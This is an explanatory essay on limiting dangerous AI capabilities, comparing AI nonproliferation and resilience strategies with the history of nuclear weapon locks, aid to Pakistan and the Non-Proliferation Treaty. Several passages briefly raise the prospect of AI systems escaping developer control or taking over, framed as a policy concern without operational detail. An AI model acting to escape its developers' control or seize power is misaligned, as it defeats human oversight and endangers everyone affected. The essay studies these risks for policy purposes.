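Suppose a dangerous capability initially cost $100 million to train, and the cost fell by a factor of ten every two years, as in the first section's GPT-3 example. Enforcement would have to widen as follows.

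| Years after the first model | Cost of matching it | Whom enforcers would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | Large technology companies and states |
| 2 | $10 million | Well-funded start-ups |
| 4 | $1 million | Small companies and university departments |
| 6 | $100,000 | Many private individuals |
| 8 | $10,000 | Anyone who could afford a used car |

If enforcers can monitor everyone able to spend more than *B* dollars, and the capability costs *C* dollars at first, they can contain it for 2 × log₁₀(*C*/*B*) years. To contain it for two more years, they must lower *B* tenfold and monitor far more people. Doubling the price of computing for outsiders also has a modest effect, delaying them by about seven months. The GPT-3 example is weak evidence for the exact rate, but if the capability's cost falls by any steady percentage, each further delay requires monitoring many more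 people than the one before.

This calculation covers only people who train their own model. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Bernardi and colleagues made much the same argument in 2024. They cited an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3, and warned that limits on an absolute level of capability might someday apply to individual citizens. They thought limits based on relative performance could remain feasible for longer.

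Toner uses a thought experiment to show how keeping dangerous AI from terrorists differs from controlling nuclear weapons. In it, a small nuclear weapon requires less uranium, and less enrichment, each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants and large stocks of uranium. Later they would have to track small shipments and modest workshops. Eventually, because ordinary soil contains a few grams of uranium per tonne, they would have to treat anyone with a large enough plot of land as a possible weapons maker. Inspections would become more invasive each year but catch a smaller share of offenders.

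Nuclear technology did not develop this way, so inspectors can still concentrate on scarce materials and large facilities. AI may be even harder to contain than the imaginary uranium, because copying a model doesn't use it up. But the comparison is weaker in one respect, because an AI's advice on making a virus is not a finished weapon, as a bomb made from soil would be. The terrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can try to block those too.

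Toner considers one argument for focusing on frontier models even when the worry is terrorism. The most advanced models might protect people from older ones, with "GPT-6-level" cyberdefence stopping "GPT-5-level" attacks. She thinks this could work in some cases, but only if people use the better model for defence. A hospital that still runs old software gains nothing from the existence of an excellent defensive AI. The frontier's lead is therefore useful mainly because it gives people time to prepare.

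### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls that time an adaptation buffer. The most advanced models show what terrorists will soon be able to do, and society has until the capability becomes widely available to prepare for it. She gives examples of what people could do in the meantime, while noting that she is not an expert in either computer security or biosecurity:

- Against cyberattacks, governments could help power companies and other critical services to rework their security, encourage firms to build defensive tools with the best available models, and plan for recovery from a major attack.
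- Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, fund vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring.

She describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay its end through limited nonproliferation, for example by keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before anyone releases an equivalent for download. The other is to start preparing earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities. AI companies can run *uplift trials*, which test how much a model improves people's ability to carry out a dangerous task. If a trial shows that models are close to helping novices, defenders can begin work before any model does. Forecasting doesn't restrict anyone, so it avoids the problem of ever wider enforcement.

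Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes an attempt to use a buffer period for defensive work. The company gives selected organisations early access to models with strong cyber capabilities, and plans to add more infrastructure providers and maintainers of widely used open-source software.

Toner's plan depends on people using the buffer well. In April 2025, she judged that it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. Ten months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, described efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. This finding is consistent with Toner's call for large and urgent projects, but it suggests that a warning alone does not produce them.

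Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is also narrower than her title suggests. She criticises them for trying to prevent the spread of misusable AI indefinitely, but they too see their controls as a way to gain time. They propose much stricter controls than she does, though she also favours some delay. The two sides mainly disagree about how much to spend, and how much freedom to give up, for each additional year of delay.

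### Arguing from misuse when the worry is takeover

Toner also criticises how some people argue for nonproliferation. In public, they talk about terrorists and imply that access to dangerous AI must remain restricted indefinitely. When she questions them, many turn out to be at least as worried that AI itself will take over, and to expect AI to advance so fast that the restrictions would matter only briefly. She suspects they talk about terrorists because a takeover sounds "wacky", and calls misuse a "fig leaf". Listeners then hear a case for permanent, intrusive controls and reject it, though many advocates only wanted to delay the release of new capabilities by a year or two.

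Toner bases this charge on her own conversations and names nobody. She says it does not apply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who state openly that this part of their plan concerns malicious use. People can also sincerely worry about both dangers. The criticism is still useful, because an argument about one danger often fails to justify measures proposed against the other.

| | Misuse by terrorists | Loss of control |
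|---|---|---|
| Who must be stopped | People with harmful aims | Any developer that can't control its AI, whatever its aims |
| Target | A fixed capability, including in old and cheap models | At first, the most advanced systems |
| Duration | Until defences are ready | Until researchers know how to control such systems |
| Suitable measures | Safeguards, delayed release, vaccines, better computer security | Limits on the largest computing clusters, inspections agreed between states, alignment research |

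Toner says export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to limit who can build a cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips. She is similarly pessimistic about using chip firmware against terrorists, but thinks that with much more technical work it could help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

Confusing terrorist misuse with AI takeover can also make a policy too weak. Suppose a government worried about a takeover adopts strong safeguards designed to prevent bioterrorism. A company could comply fully, refuse every dangerous request from the public, and still lose control of an AI inside its own laboratory.

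Toner exempts loss of control from her argument because she is much less confident that people could adapt to it. People have long experience of adapting to technologies that give criminals more power, but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. But her point about costs may still apply. If AI at a certain level of capability can take over the world, that level is also fixed and will become cheaper to reach. Limits on the frontier would then hold only for a time, much as Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*.

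She also concedes that adaptation may not prevent misuse. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Adaptation could fail against even a single threat if the buffer is very short or the defences are hard to build. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

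### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further than Toner in opposing restriction. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson replied that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

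They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose products a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal democratic procedures, for example through an emergency declaration.

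An intervention may have only some of these marks, but each one it has means it needs a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls modest, because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. They also have little objection to voluntary testing before a model's release, which could give defenders time to prepare. But they doubt that such measures can keep a capability from terrorists for long, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. A government determined to maintain nonproliferation would have to license new models, restrict open weights and limit access even to models that companies run themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance how far they would go.

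That is a reasonable demand, though one of their own examples shows that governments do sometimes stop. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to criminalise distributing bomb-making information on the internet. The law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime, which moved the burden from everyone who published the information to those responsible for harm.

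Kapoor and Narayanan object on practical grounds that nonproliferation is brittle. If a society relies on keeping AI scarce, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could remove its protection all at once, and the damage would be worse because nobody had prepared. Resilience spreads defences across many institutions and works whether or not an attacker used AI.

Their main evidence comes from computer security. The internet made new attacks possible, including self-copying programs that caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, distributing fixes more quickly and paying outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools such as *fuzzers*, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers can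 download these tools for free, but defenders have benefited more, partly because they have better access to their own systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful. For a time, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run. Computer security is also a favourable example for them, because defenders can repair a program within hours of finding a flaw, while nobody can repair human immune systems that quickly.

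For biological attacks, they would therefore concentrate on the steps after the AI gives its advice, such as buying materials and using specialised equipment. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures also restrict access, and Bernardi and colleagues classify them as *avoidance*, which makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly to attempt. They distinguish this from *defence*, which makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and *remedy*, which limits the damage afterwards. Against an attack on a power grid, for example, defence might include AI that detects intruders, and remedy might include spare equipment and a plan for rapid repairs. The argument between resilience and nonproliferation is partly about whether to control access to AI or to the other things an attacker needs. Controlling materials burdens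 far fewer people, but may not be easy. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, notes that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive facilities that make nuclear arms control easier.

Resilience is also politically difficult because it requires legislators, several government agencies and thousands of local organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the US federal government is not known for competence at this. They think this is partly why restricting a few AI companies is appealing, but they would rather improve ordinary policymaking. Slow government reform may come too late, however, if a dangerous capability will be widespread within months.

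### What delay can buy

Supporters of restriction can accept the whole case for resilience and still want delay, because defences take time to build. Suppose society needs three years to prepare for a certain kind of attack, and terrorists with the necessary AI make two attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success before the defences are ready and a much smaller chance afterwards. If the AI becomes available at once, terrorists make six attempts during the three years, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. If governments delay its spread by two years while the defences are being built, terrorists make only two attempts before they are ready, and the chance falls to about 10%.

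This benefit depends on preparation and the length of the delay. If nobody starts preparing until the AI has spread, society faces the same 26% risk two years later. A three-month delay, which is closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction can achieve, lowers the risk to about 25%. Three months might still help against a cyberattack that defenders can block with a quick software repair, but it is too short to develop a new vaccine.

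The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes this reasoning in its definition of unacceptable risk. It compares the danger from releasing a model with the harm that society can absorb. The danger depends on the model's capabilities, the attackers likely to use it and the setting in which they use it. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable a few years later. The framework adds that releasing weights can strengthen resilience in ways that closed models cannot, so waiting also has a downside for defenders.

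A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) emphasise in *Beyond the Binary*, but one that has waited too long can still release them. This favours caution when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, especially if someone might later discover how to make it more capable.

Some attacks might spread faster than any defence could respond, however well people had prepared. For example, an engineered virus might infect much of the world before doctors noticed it. Such attacks are the strongest reason to restrict AI, since resilience would offer little protection against them. But temporary restriction also achieves least against them, because if no defence will ever be ready, delay only postpones the attack. Governments would have to keep the capability from every terrorist indefinitely, even as it became cheaper to obtain, or stop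 anyone from creating it in the first place.

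## Locks on nuclear weapons, and whether to share them

American nuclear weapons are the clearest historical example of system-level control. By the early 1960s the United States had placed hundreds of warheads in Europe for its allies' aircraft and missiles. It then began fitting the warheads with locks to prevent unauthorized use. The locks could not stop another country from building its own bomb, but American officials hoped that allies with access to well-controlled American weapons would not want to build one. Later, the United States had to decide whether to offer similar locks to countries that already had the bomb.

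### Always and never

A government with nuclear weapons wants them to work every time it orders their use, and never at any other time. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this the *always/never problem*, a term coined by Peter Feaver, another political scientist. *Positive control* measures ensure that an authorised order leads to a launch, while *negative control* measures prevent a launch without such an order. The two conflict. A bomb that lies in pieces in a vault is safe from a rogue officer but useless in a surprise attack. A bomb on an aircraft whose pilot may decide when to drop it is ready for such an attack, but the pilot could drop it without an order.

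Governments resolve the conflict differently. Under an *assertive* system, the central leadership keeps the power to release weapons, while under a *delegative* one, commanders in the field have it. Narang points out that some states lack the United States' robust communications and need a nuclear force that won't fail in an emergency. Such a state may keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it during a crisis, which would raise the risk of unauthorised use when soldiers were most frightened and confused.

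A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a warhead from detonating until someone enters the right code. It is a form of negative control that mainly prevents people who have the weapon but not the code from using it. It does not stop a leader who has the code from ordering a reckless attack or a launch based on a false alarm. Other safety features, not the PAL, keep a warhead from exploding in a fire or a plane crash. A thief who cannot detonate a locked bomb still has the nuclear material inside it.

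### How worry about allies led to the locks

Under joint custody, a NATO ally owned the aircraft or missile, and American officers kept the warhead until the president released it. President John F. Kennedy doubted that this was secure. According to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, he wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law". Officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally ill soldier might try to fire one. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending warheads to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way.

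The administration issued a directive on unauthorised use of NATO's weapons in April 1961, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*. Kennedy made the main decision in June 1962, when he committed the government in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces. He based the decision on a review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might achieve, in order of technical difficulty.

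| Purpose of the lock | Wiesner's assessment in 1962 |
|---|---|
| Stopping a single disturbed person from using a weapon | Existing measures already did this in part, and locks would probably be decisive |
| Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control | Outside the scope of his review |
| Preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle | Locks would certainly deter it |
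| Making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force | Impossible to achieve fully unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock |

The last purpose is the closest to nonproliferation, because a country that seizes a usable bomb has acquired one. The locks of 1962 were therefore least effective for the purpose that would have most directly limited the spread of weapons.

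The technology was simple. Larger missiles and most aircraft bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code. On bombs that were hard to convert, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, and soldiers would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. The same safes would hold the plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a missile so small that troops might carry it close to the front.

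The protection a lock gave depended on who knew the code. If a distant headquarters held it, nobody at the base could misuse the weapon, but a broken communications link would leave the weapon useless in a war. If the American officer guarding the weapon held it, the weapon was as ready as before, but the lock did not protect against misuse by that officer. Wiesner thought the locks would not make the weapons less reliable mechanically, and he called getting the code to the right people "a communication and management problem".

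Wiesner estimated that the full programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The cheapest option would have cost about $3 million, but covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft kept ready for immediate take-off. Kennedy chose the full programme and ordered urgent research on better locks. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work ahead of most other government projects.

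### Did the locks keep allies from building their own bombs?

Five weeks before Kennedy's directive, officials told members of Congress that the United States would resume sending warheads to allied forces. The record of the meeting, *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), contains an early version of the argument that sharing nuclear weapons prevents proliferation. Bundy said NATO had to hold together in a single nuclear position or risk breaking up into "a series of national nuclear capabilities". An ally with American warheads on its aircraft would have less reason to pay for a bomb programme.

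Senator Henry Jackson thought the policy was a form of proliferation. He warned that the policy would make it harder to persuade the Soviet Union not to give nuclear weapons to its satellites and eventually to China. He suggested that the allies' strike aircraft carry ordinary bombs and that only American aircraft carry nuclear ones. Bundy replied that the Soviets knew about the warheads and accepted that the United States had custody of them.

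Custody was therefore essential to Bundy's case, and the locks were meant to make it more convincing. Officials at the briefing wanted to avoid publicity about the details of custody until the locks made it more effective. But they did not wait for the locks before sending more weapons. The number of warheads for allied forces was to rise from about 500 to nearly 1,600 by July 1962, two years before Wiesner expected the last locks to be in place. System-level control, or the promise of it, made the government willing to spread its weapons more widely, which for a time increased the number of poorly protected warheads.

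Later history is broadly consistent with Bundy's prediction. Dalton (2026), a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that American alliances, along with international institutions and domestic laws, have kept the number of nuclear states remarkably low. Italy, which hosted American missiles, considered a bomb programme and dropped it. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, describes the underlying bargain, in which the United States promised to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and they agreed not to acquire their own.

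This does not show that the locks, or even the warheads, made the difference. Sweden also abandoned its plans for a bomb, though it was then outside NATO and had no American warheads. Britain and France, both NATO members, had tested their own bombs before Kennedy's directive and kept their arsenals afterwards. Joint custody also predated the locks, so the locks at most strengthened an existing arrangement. They may even have worked against nonproliferation. A lock whose code is in Washington makes it obvious that an ally cannot use the weapon unless an American president agrees, and a government that doubts the president's resolve may want a bomb of its own.

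The officials also had motives besides preventing proliferation. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that the United States had already sold its allies the aircraft and missiles and so felt bound to supply the warheads. He admitted that this was the wrong order. Bundy was defending a decision to sceptical legislators, so he had a reason to stress its benefits for nonproliferation.

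The locks most plausibly helped indirectly, by making American officials more comfortable about placing weapons with allies, which made America's promise to protect those allies more believable. The current debate about "friendly proliferation", the idea that the United States could allow or help some allies to build nuclear weapons, supports this view of what matters. Dalton notes that the idea has supporters in Washington and in allied capitals such as Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw. In Chevreuil's study, published by the think tank CSIS, 40 of the 42 experts said that people in their circles often discuss it. The debate has grown as the United States has reconsidered its foreign policy, and better locks would do little to reassure an ally that doubts America would defend it.

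### Helping a country that already has the bomb

The United States has also considered giving locks to countries outside its alliances. The case for this is fairly simple when the country is an established rival. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared PAL technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. The Soviet Union already had a large arsenal, so helping it to control its weapons could hardly encourage it to acquire them, and an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

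A new nuclear state presents a dilemma. Its weapons may be poorly protected because it built them in secret and in a hurry. Help with locks, guards and storage would make theft or unauthorised use less likely. But the help may also have harmful effects:

- It may reward the country for building the bomb, and encourage others to expect the same treatment.
- It may reveal secrets. Engineers have to fit an advanced lock to a warhead's electronics, so the helper may have to disclose something about its own designs, and the recipient something about its own.
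- It may encourage the recipient to keep more weapons ready to fire, because its leaders trust the locks to prevent misuse.

RAND reports that American policymakers decided against giving PALs to Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would raise the overall risk.

Suppose, for example, that a lock makes each weapon that is ready to fire a quarter as likely to cause an unauthorised explosion. If the country then keeps four times as many weapons ready, the risk of an unauthorised explosion returns to its original level. Other risks will have grown, because having more weapons ready makes it easier for the country's leaders to launch by mistake, which the lock does not prevent. The benefit would also disappear if the prospect of help led to four times as many nuclear states, or if it doubled both the number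 of states and the number of weapons each kept ready.

These numbers are illustrative, and the real effects could be much smaller. Governments usually build nuclear weapons because they fear their enemies or want prestige, so few are likely to build them just to get free locks. The effect on readiness seems more likely, because sharing locks would remove one of the recipient's reasons for keeping its weapons apart from its missiles and aircraft.

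### What Pakistan received

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials debated whether to help protect its arsenal, and whether to include PALs in that help. *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2007) describes the legal difficulty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and related rules restrict nuclear assistance to other countries. American officials could often share equipment with uses outside nuclear weapons, such as fences and radiation detectors, but not equipment useful only in a nuclear weapon, even if its purpose was safety. Experts agree that a PAL has no other real use.

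The law thus allowed the United States to help secure the buildings where nuclear weapons were kept, but not to put locks on the weapons themselves. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes a reported secret $100 million programme that gave Pakistan intrusion detectors, surveillance and identification systems, fencing, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. These measures make it harder for outsiders to reach a weapon, but they are much less useful against an insider who is allowed near one, the danger that a coded lock addresses best.

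Accounts differ on whether Pakistan also received help with the locks themselves. The journalist Steve Coll reported in 2006 that American officials had concluded that sharing PAL equipment would be legally problematic. NBC had reported in 2004 that the United States was helping Pakistan to develop secret authorisation codes. Robert Windrem, who produced the NBC report, told CJR that American and Pakistani experts had discussed the logic and mechanics of PALs, and that a former senior CIA official had confirmed the assistance. Pakistan denied receiving American PALs and said it had developed its own.

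Windrem thought the distinction between sharing ideas and sharing devices mattered little for security, because a country that can build a nuclear weapon can easily make a lock for it. If he is right, explaining how the devices work gave Pakistan most of the security benefit of having them. But the distinction mattered for nonproliferation. George Bunn, a lawyer who helped draft the Nonproliferation Treaty, thought its text was unclear about such talks, but that other American and international rules probably prohibited them. Coll said some officials feared that bending the rules for Pakistan would weaken the American case against Iran, which relied on those same rules.

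The help that Pakistan did receive seems to have been useful. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, judged that substantial American assistance had left the arsenal largely safe and secure in peacetime. The limit to peacetime matters because, in a crisis, a government may move weapons out of guarded storage and give more people access to them. Fences and cameras at the storage site then protect very little, but a lock inside the warhead stays with it.

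### Condemn, strike or assist

Pakistan's case was one version of a problem that Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, had analysed with formal models. They started from the premise that denying a country critical materials may persuade it to give up its weapons programme, but makes its arsenal more likely to be unsafe if it continues. If the country does continue, the United States can keep condemning the programme and hope the country gives it up, attack to stop it from becoming a nuclear power, or accept that nonproliferation has failed and help make the weapons safe.

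Feaver and Niou argue that the right choice depends on whether American leaders are "purists" or "pragmatists" about proliferation, on the other country's size, friendliness to the United States and willingness to take risks, and on how far its nuclear program has advanced. They distinguish four stages: before the country has a weapon, between building one and deploying it, during deployment, and at full deployment.

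Condemnation is most promising early in a weapons programme, when the country has invested less and has no weapon to surrender. It should also work better on a government that values good relations with the United States or is unwilling to risk isolation. An attack is also easier early, because the target cannot yet retaliate with a nuclear weapon, and easier still against a small country with few facilities. Assistance is of little use until there is a weapon to protect. It becomes more attractive once a country has deployed its arsenal, when persuasion has failed and an attack could start a nuclear war. It is also easier to justify for a friendly country, whose weapons are less likely to be aimed at the helper. A strict purist would refuse to assist in any of these cases, because assisting means giving up the goal of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

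The best policy toward a country that already has the bomb can undermine the best policy toward countries that might build one. If the United States always ended up helping new nuclear states, its condemnation of countries seeking the bomb would deter them less. To discourage the next country, it would have to refuse help that would make the latest one safer.

Feaver and Niou examine a related problem, using North Korea as an example of a small enemy. They treat the confrontation as a *signalling game*, in which each side is unsure what kind of opponent it faces and tries to infer this from the other's actions. North Korea wants an outcome in which the United States never attacks, whether or not it is willing to. The United States wants one in which North Korea never deploys a weapon, whatever kind of opponent it is. Each therefore has an incentive to seem more determined than it may be.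 An early American offer of safety advice could weaken the American position, because North Korea might take it as a sign that no attack was coming.

### Sharing AI safety techniques with China

RAND applied this history to AI in January 2025. China develops some of the most advanced AI systems, and a serious accident with one of them could harm people in other countries. The United States therefore has an interest in making Chinese AI safer, as it did in making Soviet weapons safer. But many techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable, whereas a PAL does not make a bomb more powerful.

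| What the United States might share | How it improves safety | How it could help China in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI to produce answers that people rate highly | Teaches the AI to behave as its developers want | Can teach any values, including Communist Party ideology |
| Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Warn developers about what a system can do | Can become material for training those abilities |
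| Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | May provide evidence that a system is safe to use | Has in a few cases inspired more efficient AI designs |
| Risk-management rules, agreed danger thresholds and experience of running a safety institute | Help organisations notice risks and respond to them | Reveals few technical secrets |

RAND considers the topics in the last row the safer choice. Interpretability has led to more efficient designs, which are a particular worry because they would help developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips. US export controls are meant to put China in that position. In *incident reporting*, another non-technical topic, companies tell the authorities when an AI system causes harm or nearly does so. The United States might gain more than it gives on this topic, since all three of China's AI regulations already require some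 form of incident reporting.

Sharing safety techniques could also encourage risk-taking, a danger that resembles the worry about Pakistan's readiness. RAND compares these techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which can allow people to drive faster and more dangerously. If Chinese officials trusted an AI system more, they might use it in weapons or critical infrastructure while it was still unreliable. Even advice on risk management could have this effect, so withholding technical secrets does not remove the danger entirely.

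One objection is that China's researchers will soon discover most of these techniques themselves. RAND accepts that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. This reply works best for unpublished discoveries and is weak for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which American researchers described publicly years ago and Chinese developers already use. Sharing advice on a technique both countries know well would reveal little, so judging each technique by what is still secret about it makes more sense than avoiding technical subjects altogether.

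RAND's cautious approach also has a drawback. A PAL physically prevented unauthorised use, but a reporting rule or an agreed danger threshold does not make an AI system behave well. A Chinese developer about to lose control of a powerful AI may need the kind of technical knowledge that RAND would withhold. Pakistan's experience suggests the intermediate option of sharing protection that is separate from the dangerous technology. For AI, this might include methods for preventing the theft of model weights, although American intelligence agencies may not want China's laboratories to become harder to infiltrate.

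RAND also recommends starting talks now, even if they only involve meetings and general statements of agreement. It argues that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made cooperation on PALs possible, and that a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. The evidence is weak, because there are only three cases and Pakistan's also involved legal obstacles and the fear of higher readiness. But talks take little effort, and experts who know each other can respond faster if the two governments later decide to share more.

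Such contacts can also lapse. In 2016 China and the United States jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, reports that their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, as part of an unofficial dialogue that began in 2018.

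## The spread of nuclear weapons since 1945

In March 1963, nine months after ordering locks for NATO's warheads, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Carl Robichaud points out in the magazine *Asterisk* that almost every other invention of the 1940s, including the jet engine and the electronic computer, has spread around the world. He therefore thinks the limited spread of nuclear weapons is an encouraging precedent for people who want to limit AI.

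### Forecasts and counts

Kennedy based his warning on a secret study that Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, had given him a month earlier. McNamara named eight countries that might have nuclear weapons by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. Only China and Israel had them by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them. The other four never built any.

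McNamara judged fairly well which countries might want the bomb, but he was badly wrong to expect that many more would build weapons soon afterwards. He expected this because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. After India's test, the CIA listed ten countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons, but only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them since.

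In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller counts attempts to get the bomb from 1954 onwards. In the list he uses, a country *pursues* the bomb if it takes an important step towards one, such as a cabinet-level decision. A country only *explores* the bomb if it seriously considers building one but takes no major step. The following totals also include the three countries that had the bomb before 1954.

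| Outcome | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had the bomb before 1954 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 3 |
| Pursued it later and succeeded | France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea | 7 |
| Pursued it without success | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan | 10 |
| Explored it only | Romania, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia | At least 4 |

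Half of the twenty countries that pursued a bomb got one. Some classifications are debatable. Scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a weapon, and Miller treated the Iranian and Syrian programmes as possibly still active in 2017. The last row covers only countries with nuclear power programmes, so it leaves out some that considered a bomb. But under any plausible correction, most countries never tried to get one.

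### How much the treaty explains

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. The treaty and the inspections, export controls and threat of sanctions that support it make up the nonproliferation regime. The regime cannot explain much of the gap between McNamara's eight countries and the two that had the bomb by 1973, because it hardly existed at the time. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary without stopping anyone from crossing it. Suppliers did not agree on a list of items that required inspections until 1974, after India's test had alarmed them.

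The low rate of proliferation among members is also weak evidence that the treaty works, because countries that wanted a bomb could stay out. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out at first, and four of the six built weapons. The members that cheated are more informative. Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria all worked towards a bomb while they belonged to the treaty, and only North Korea has built one. But membership was not the only obstacle. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and UN teams destroyed Iraq's remaining programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

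Alliances explain why several countries never built nuclear weapons. Australia, Japan and West Germany had American protection, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Sweden also refrained from building them, although it belonged to no alliance.

Many other countries had little use for a bomb. Those without a dangerous enemy would have spent heavily on a weapon that made their neighbours more hostile. The NPT may have reduced demand further, since a country that trusts its neighbours not to build a bomb has less need of its own. Latin American governments created a zone free of nuclear weapons in 1967, which all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined.

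These causes reinforced one another, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the shortfall. Alliances and lack of demand probably explain most of the early restraint. The regime mattered more from the mid-1970s, when it made the remaining attempts slower and easier to notice. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or obtained stricter inspections.

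The regime limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons much better than it limited the number of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended, according to Robichaud. The group allowed to have a technology can therefore stay small while the danger from its members grows.

### Why the first planners distrusted inspection

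In 1946 an American government committee produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan for the international control of atomic energy. The authors observed that a country needs the same industry and technology for atomic weapons as for peaceful atomic energy. They then considered the obvious solution, in which every country promises not to build bombs and inspectors check that it keeps the promise. They concluded that this could not provide security, for roughly these reasons:

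1. Countries would legally own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors, so finding such a plant would prove nothing about its owner's intentions.
2. Inspectors would have to notice when a small part of a large, legal flow of material went missing. This would require as much expertise as running the plant, but few talented scientists would want a career in policing other people's work.
3. Every country with such plants would be close to a bomb. Each would fear that another would break the agreement first, and would want to be ready.

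The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international authority own and run all the dangerous stages of nuclear production, while countries kept the safer ones. Any enrichment plant in national hands would then break the rules, so inspectors would not need to work out what its owner wanted it for. The plan failed because neither the American nor the Soviet government was willing to rely on it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

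### The treaty's bargain

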